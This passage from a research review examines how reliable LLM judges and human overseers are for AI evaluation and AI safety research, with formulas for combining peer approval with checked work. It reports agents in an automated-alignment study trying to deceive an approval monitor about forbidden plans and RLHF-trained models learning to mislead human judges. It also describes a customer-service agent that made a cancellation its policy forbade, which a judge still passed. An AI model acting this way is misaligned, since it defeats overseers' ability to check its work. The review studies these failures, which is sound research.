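The decision models' most confident errors are stronger evidence that AI judges share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 of these errors by Jev and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96 percent repeated Jev's error. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected figure would be about 50 percent, after allowing for how often each judge made that kind of error. For the Decider, the figures were 86 and 48 percent. Many of Jev's errors were on items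 where the human raters had disagreed, so some may not have been clear mistakes.

The 2026 studies therefore support the earlier finding that models share errors, even when they come from different companies. The evidence is less clear on whether the problem is still growing. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three LLM judges with more expensive ones from the same companies, 95 percent of verdicts repeated Jev's errors and 80 percent repeated the Decider's. These rates were no higher than before, but two of the three replacements were older models, and the study included no flagship models.

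### Agreement without the answers

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on work that a computer program can mark. It gave AI agents 3,808 tasks that required calling several software tools in the right order. Six LLM judges scored the agents' plans, sometimes with a correct plan for reference and sometimes without. The judges gave the same score 79.1 percent of the time with the reference and 92.6 percent of the time without it.

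The judges agreed more when they had less information because, without a reference plan, the prompt made full marks the default, so judges that noticed no problem all gave the same score. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also higher without the reference, at 0.56 compared with 0.42. But the averages imply that chance alone would have produced about 83 percent agreement without the reference and 64 percent with it.

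Accuracy did not follow agreement. The reference plan made two of the judges more accurate by the program's standard, but lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Those two tended to penalize plans that would have worked but used a different order. In a follow-up test on hard tasks, Gemini matched the program 78.9 percent of the time whether it had the right reference or one from a different task, and 84.6 percent of the time with no reference.

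Polling the six judges did not help either. On hard tasks without a reference, the panel agreed with the program 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.8 percent for the best single judge. The program is imperfect because it sometimes penalizes harmless additions to a plan. In a check of 120 tasks, it agreed with a person on 92.7 percent of scores.

### A consistent judge that was usually wrong

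*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 simulated customer service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. In one, an airline's AI agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed the agent, but the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, failed it.

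The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it scored the same conversations twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96 percent of conversations and the benchmark 53 percent, so agreement by chance alone would also have been about 53 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.07.

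To find out whether the benchmark or the judge was wrong, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. After Im weighted the sample to represent all the conversations, the benchmark's scoring matched their overall verdict 76.6 percent of the time and the judge matched it 49.6 percent. The judge was wrong more often, nearly always because it passed an agent that had failed. The benchmark also wrongly failed 9 of the 55 conversations that the people considered correct in every respect.

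The human labels also have weaknesses. Im and a colleague were the only two labelers. They initially disagreed about some aspect of 62 conversations and settled those labels by discussion. The main results held when Im used only the labels they had agreed on independently.

Im also tried giving the judge the company's policy and using stronger models. The table compares some of these judges with the benchmark's scoring and with a simple rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

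| Evaluator | Matched people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The stronger model was a better judge, but it still missed more than half of the forbidden changes. When given the policy, it caught all of them but also failed most of the agents that had done nothing wrong. The simple rule, which doesn't use a language model, did at least as well as any of the judges. But somebody has to specify for each task whether the agent should change anything, and the rule cannot check whether the agent made the right change.

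### Agreement on easy questions

Agreement can also predict accuracy without indicating how skilled the judges are. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, analyzed 928 three-month forecasts of asset prices from a commercial research platform. Each came from seven AI advisors, all using Google's Gemini models but with different instructions for analyzing investments. In the quarter of cases where the advisors agreed most, their average forecast missed the actual return by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 21.1 where they agreed least.

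This is weaker evidence for trusting the advisors when they agree than it appears, because they mostly agreed about assets whose prices don't move much, and those are easy for anyone to forecast. A forecast that every price would stay the same missed by 9.9 points in the first group and 21.2 in the second. An investor could have picked out predictable assets at least as well by looking at past price swings. The quarter of assets with the smallest swings had an average error of 8.0 points, although that advantage over agreement almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four batches of forecasts.

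An organizer can run the same check on a panel of judges by comparing the panel with a trivial rule, such as passing every item. If the rule is also more accurate on items where the judges agree than on items where they disagree, agreement may show only that an item is easy.

### When panels help

Panels of models can still be useful. Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller models from different families did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but argues that the two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge. In Kohli's study, the nine models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average and the panel 72 percent, so the panel was better than a model picked at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for an organizer who has no answer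 key and may not know which judge is best.

In some cases the panel is more accurate than even its best member. This was true in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, which used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges, even though the 21 were worth only about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which suggests that an organizer should add a model from a new family before adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

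Panels of AI judges can also track expert opinion. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models from different companies to score AI-generated medical diagnoses, then compared their scores with 300 from expert panels. The models generally agreed well with the experts but were consistently stricter. The researchers could correct for this because they had the experts' scores. The three models agreed closely with one another, so their agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

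A panel of AI judges may be least informative when people disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners and 26 models on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the 12 grades the examiners did not contest, all 29 raters' average scores fell within the same narrow range. On the other three grades, one examiner gave very low marks and two gave high ones, and the models did not divide in the same way. Testing the models only on the uncontested grades would have shown nearly perfect agreement with the examiners.

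### Screening without an answer key

An organizer can still rule out some bad judges before asking experts for help. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe checks for judges of an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. They look for missing or constant scores, compare inexpensive judges with two leading commercial ones, and test whether judges favor models from their own family. They then check whether the choice between two coaching models depends on who is judging.

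The checks showed that one coaching model's answers were often cut off, which had affected its scores. They also showed that one commercial judge had flagged facts as invented when no other judge did. Those flags could be false alarms, or that judge could be the only one that was right. Like peer prediction, these checks cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. DeShong and colleagues' last step is therefore to compare the judges with experts, which they had not yet done.

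*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) creates test items by altering existing ones. Rewriting a good response so that it clearly breaks the rules should change the verdict, while rewording it, adding blank lines or making it longer without changing its content should not. The software also repeats items to check the judge's consistency. None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes in layout generally reduced reliability more than rewording did. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, so small differences between judges mean little.

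Im's judge would have passed the repetition test almost perfectly, since it nearly always gave the same wrong verdict twice. Planted violations are more useful because they can expose a mistake that every judge makes. When Dev and colleagues inserted violations into 16 records of AI agents at work, three of the judges caught 14 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. But somebody has to think of a violation before planting it, and planting it well isn't easy. The researchers used a language model to insert the violations, and people had to correct 14 of the 16 records.

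## How can overseers be chosen for work that no one can fully check?

Testing overseers with a planted violation works only if somebody can already recognize a violation. An organization that needs an overseer for research it doesn't understand may have no such person, or may be unable to identify one.

### When only experts can recognize experts

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, examines the hardest version of this problem, in which outsiders have no way to tell good experts from bad ones. Most fields give them some way. Anyone can see whether a thrown axe hits its target. People who understand nothing about aeronautical engineering can still trust the profession, and therefore its licenses, because planes rarely crash. Outsiders can judge other fields, such as particle physics, only through a neighboring field. Nuclear engineers rely on particle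 physics, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if outsiders can't test it either directly or through another field. His likeliest examples are morality and art.

Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on subjects where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, because anyone able to pick the right adviser wouldn't need one. Nguyen disagrees, since most people who seek advice already know something about the subject. They may notice that a friend reaches in moments the conclusions that take them a month, or that they keep accepting an adviser's arguments, on reflection, as better than their own. They can also test a friend's judgment on matters they understand, then rely on it where they know they have a blind spot.

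All of these methods depend on the judgment of the person choosing. Suppose a research director picks advisers by how often they agree with her on yes-or-no questions. She will tend to choose good advisers if she is usually right, but if she is usually wrong, she will tend to choose bad ones, who will then confirm many of her mistakes. Similarity scores likewise favor the wrong people when most of the crowd is wrong.

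Nguyen calls this self-reinforcement a runaway echo chamber. It doesn't require laziness or bad faith, since the director may sincerely want to be corrected. It also prevents an island from having a credential that everyone accepts, so an AI company and its critics could each choose overseers carefully and still reject each other's choices.

Nguyen finds no satisfactory remedy. People can correct some biases by examining their own opinions more critically, but here they would have to examine them with the same faulty judgment. They could instead let everybody influence them equally. In computer models by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, this helped only when people's confidence matched how often they were right. Otherwise, the group settled on whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on a true island.

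He also says that isolation is a matter of degree, and suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty. AI safety research is probably a swamp. Anyone can count how often a model gives in to a known set of harmful requests, but no similar count shows whether a future system will deceive its makers. An organization could choose overseers by their results on the testable part of the work, if skill at that part carries over to the rest.

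### Holding the experts back

Researchers who study scalable oversight often create an artificial test using sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than the overseers but less so than a group of experts. The overseers try to get correct answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the researchers then grade the results against the experts' answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried this with exam questions and with questions about long texts that participants had little time to read. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone.

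The experts' answers stand in for a realized outcome, so an organizer could also use this setup to rank overseers. Relying on the top-ranked overseer for harder work assumes that the experts were right and that the AI system behaves the same way when nobody can check it. It also assumes that the overseers who are best at catching mistakes experts know about are best at catching the ones experts would miss.

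The last assumption can fail even if each overseer's skills stay the same. For example, 10 percent of the flaws in the test tasks might be subtle and the rest obvious, while half of the flaws in the harder work are subtle.

| Overseer | Obvious flaws caught | Subtle flaws caught | All flaws caught in the test | All flaws caught in harder work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
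| Farid | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |

Elena scores higher on the test, but Farid is much better at the job. The organizer could avoid this mistake by scoring the two types of flaw separately, but a test with 50 flaws would contain only five subtle ones.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that skill at judging can carry over from one set of tasks to another. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions using only the easier problems from a competition set, and its grades still helped pick out correct solutions to the harder ones. However, hard competition problems require much the same kind of reasoning as easy ones. Results from other fields are less encouraging. For example, the ratings surgeons received for one operation did not predict their complication rates in another.

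### Safety fixes that benchmarks can score

Two studies from August 2026 illustrate how much depends on having a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

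Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, and receive a score from three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method had closed. A method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks scored zero.

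Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size. The researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent.

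The comparison favored the agents because they could revise a method after seeing its score, and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a separate test, they started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference.

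The benchmarks covered only part of what people want from a model. To catch damage elsewhere, the researchers rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's score on any of three tests of general ability, but this check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

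*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can hand measurable tasks like these even to AI systems they don't trust, but must still decide which measures are worth improving.

### Research proposals that experts have to score

The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested a decision of that sort by asking AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so an answer counted as correct if it matched an experienced researcher's preference.

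Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, little more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since researchers then agreed with members of the other pair 49 percent of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 percent, only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion.

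Baig and colleagues kept those judgments, required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would match the label 77 percent of the time. TASTE therefore consists of relatively clear cases, although an organization may most need a good judge for the proposals that divide its experts.

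The 77 percent measures how often the researchers agreed with each other. Two equally accurate researchers who make independent mistakes will agree that often if each is right about 87 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then match the labels about 87 percent of the time. But if the researchers share mistaken beliefs about which methods will work, they could agree just as often and be right much less often. They also had little time to think. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which matches the study's schedule.

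The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. The other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With 92 pairs, a random guesser's score has a standard deviation of about five points, so the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60 percent too. Fable 5 may have had some real skill, since its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it used more reasoning.

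The models made some of their errors because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told judges not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 matched the researchers 69 percent of the time.

AI models have done much better when experiments decide who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

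The two tests measure different skills. Sherburn's models worked on a fixed problem and could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, while the models in TASTE had to judge proposals without trying them. Models could also do badly on TASTE because researchers' preferences are a poor guide to which projects would succeed. Carrying out a random sample of the proposals would help distinguish these explanations.

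An easier option is to use later publications as the standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but were much worse at matching its specific approaches. *Proof of Time* proposes a similar test for judges of research ideas, using later citations and awards. These standards are forms of delayed peer approval, so a proposal for something important that the whole field overlooked would score badly on *IdeaTaste*.

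### Approval without correctness

An organization that can't check work against outcomes might train an AI system to produce whatever its evaluators approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, is an early study of how this can go wrong. The researchers trained language models on human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each program or answer to a reading question. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

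Reviewers of AI research in 2026 had a similar problem with much longer work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the records often formed wrong impressions.

In Chen and colleagues' study, an AI monitor had to approve each method before training, and some agents also tried to get that approval dishonestly. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, including eight in which the agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of those eight reached the top three for its failure. In most of the other cheating cases, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

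Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They explain in their online summary that research results can share assumptions, methods and human biases. People who overlook these connections can reach the wrong overall conclusion even if every individual result is correct.

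*Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) suggests using AIs as researchers to run experiments that test and improve evaluation methods, including scalable oversight. In Nguyen's terms, this would link the parts of the field that outsiders can check to the parts they can't.

### Combining peer approval with checked work

If an organizer can check even a small amount of a judge's work, they can combine the results with peer approval. One simple way is to treat peer approval as a number of imaginary checked items:

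(k × p + c) ÷ (k + n)

Here p is the accuracy that peer approval suggests, k is the number of checked items that peer approval counts as, n is the number of items actually checked, and c is the number of those the judge got right.

Suppose peer approval suggests that a judge is 80 percent accurate, and that approval counts as much as 20 checked items, or 16 right out of 20. If the judge then gets 18 of 30 real items right, the combined estimate is (16 + 18) ÷ 50, or 68 percent. The real items alone would give 60 percent. If the judge continues at that rate and gets 180 of 300 right, the combined estimate falls to 61 percent, because peer approval still counts as only 20 items.

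The organizer has to learn both the 80 percent and the 20 from other judges who have peer approval and checked work. The 80 percent should be the average accuracy of judges with similar approval. It shouldn't be the approval rating itself, since workers with 95 percent approval may be right much less often than that. The value of k depends on how much those judges' true accuracy varies:

k = p(1 − p) ÷ v − 1

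Here v is the variance in true accuracy among judges with the same level of peer approval.

The organizer can't observe true accuracy but can estimate how much of the variation in scores is due to luck. Suppose a few hundred judges each have peer approval that suggests 80 percent accuracy, and each has answered 30 checked items. Their scores average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.3 percentage points. Luck on 30 items would produce a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation in true accuracy is about √(11.3² − 7.1²), or 8.8 points, which makes k about 20.

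The table shows how the estimate for the judge who got 18 of 30 right depends on this variation.

| Standard deviation in true accuracy among judges with the same approval | Value of peer approval (k) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 99 items | 75% |
| 8.7 points | 20 items | 68% |
| 20 points | 3 items | 62% |

A high k is possible even when peers are poor judges of each other's accuracy, because if everyone in a pool is about equally accurate, the pool's average is a good estimate for any of them. Suppose true accuracy across the pool averages 80 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average alone is then worth 15 checked items. A peer signal that correlates at 0.6 with true accuracy would raise this to 24, but one that correlates at 0.18, about as strongly as in Burgman's workshops, would raise it to less than 16.

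The organizer should also estimate k from work similar to what the overseer will do. If peers share a misconception about a new kind of task, their approval may be much weaker evidence than it was on earlier tasks. Training an AI overseer to win approval can also weaken this evidence, so the organizer would need new checks after the training.

### Which items to check

Organizers who check whatever is easiest to check will mostly learn how a judge handles easy items. Drawing items at random from the overseer's actual work avoids this, but it is inefficient for comparing judges who usually agree. If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on 10 percent of items, only about three of 30 random checks will help show which judge is better. If the organizer draws all 30 from the disagreements, every check will show one judge right and the other wrong.

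But checking only disagreements would miss the errors that judges share. Kohli's nine AI judges were wrong on 9 percent of the items they all agreed on. The organizer can instead check a random sample from each group of items and weight the results by the group's size.

Suppose a panel agrees on 900 of 1,000 items and disagrees on 100, and the organizer checks 15 from each group. One judge is right on 14 of the agreed items and 6 of the disputed ones. Their estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 40%, or 88%. The unweighted count, 20 out of 30, would give 67%, which is too low because disputed items are half of the sample but only a tenth of the work. In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 30 ordinary random checks, so the organizer can enter it in the formula as 26.4 right out of 30.

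Checking 15 items on which the judges agree is not enough to rule out shared errors. Even if the judges are right on all 15, they could plausibly be wrong together on up to 18 percent of such items. The organizer would need to check 59 such items and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the shared error rate is below 5 percent.

Experts will be unable to check some of the randomly chosen items. Replacing these with easier ones would make the sample unrepresentative again, so the organizer should keep them and report the judge's accuracy as a range. If experts can check 24 of 30 items and the judge is right on 20 of those, accuracy on the full sample is between 67 percent (20 of 30) and 87 percent (26 of 30). If experts can check only six items and the judge is right on five, the range is 17 to 97 percent, and the organizer still has little to rely on except peer approval.
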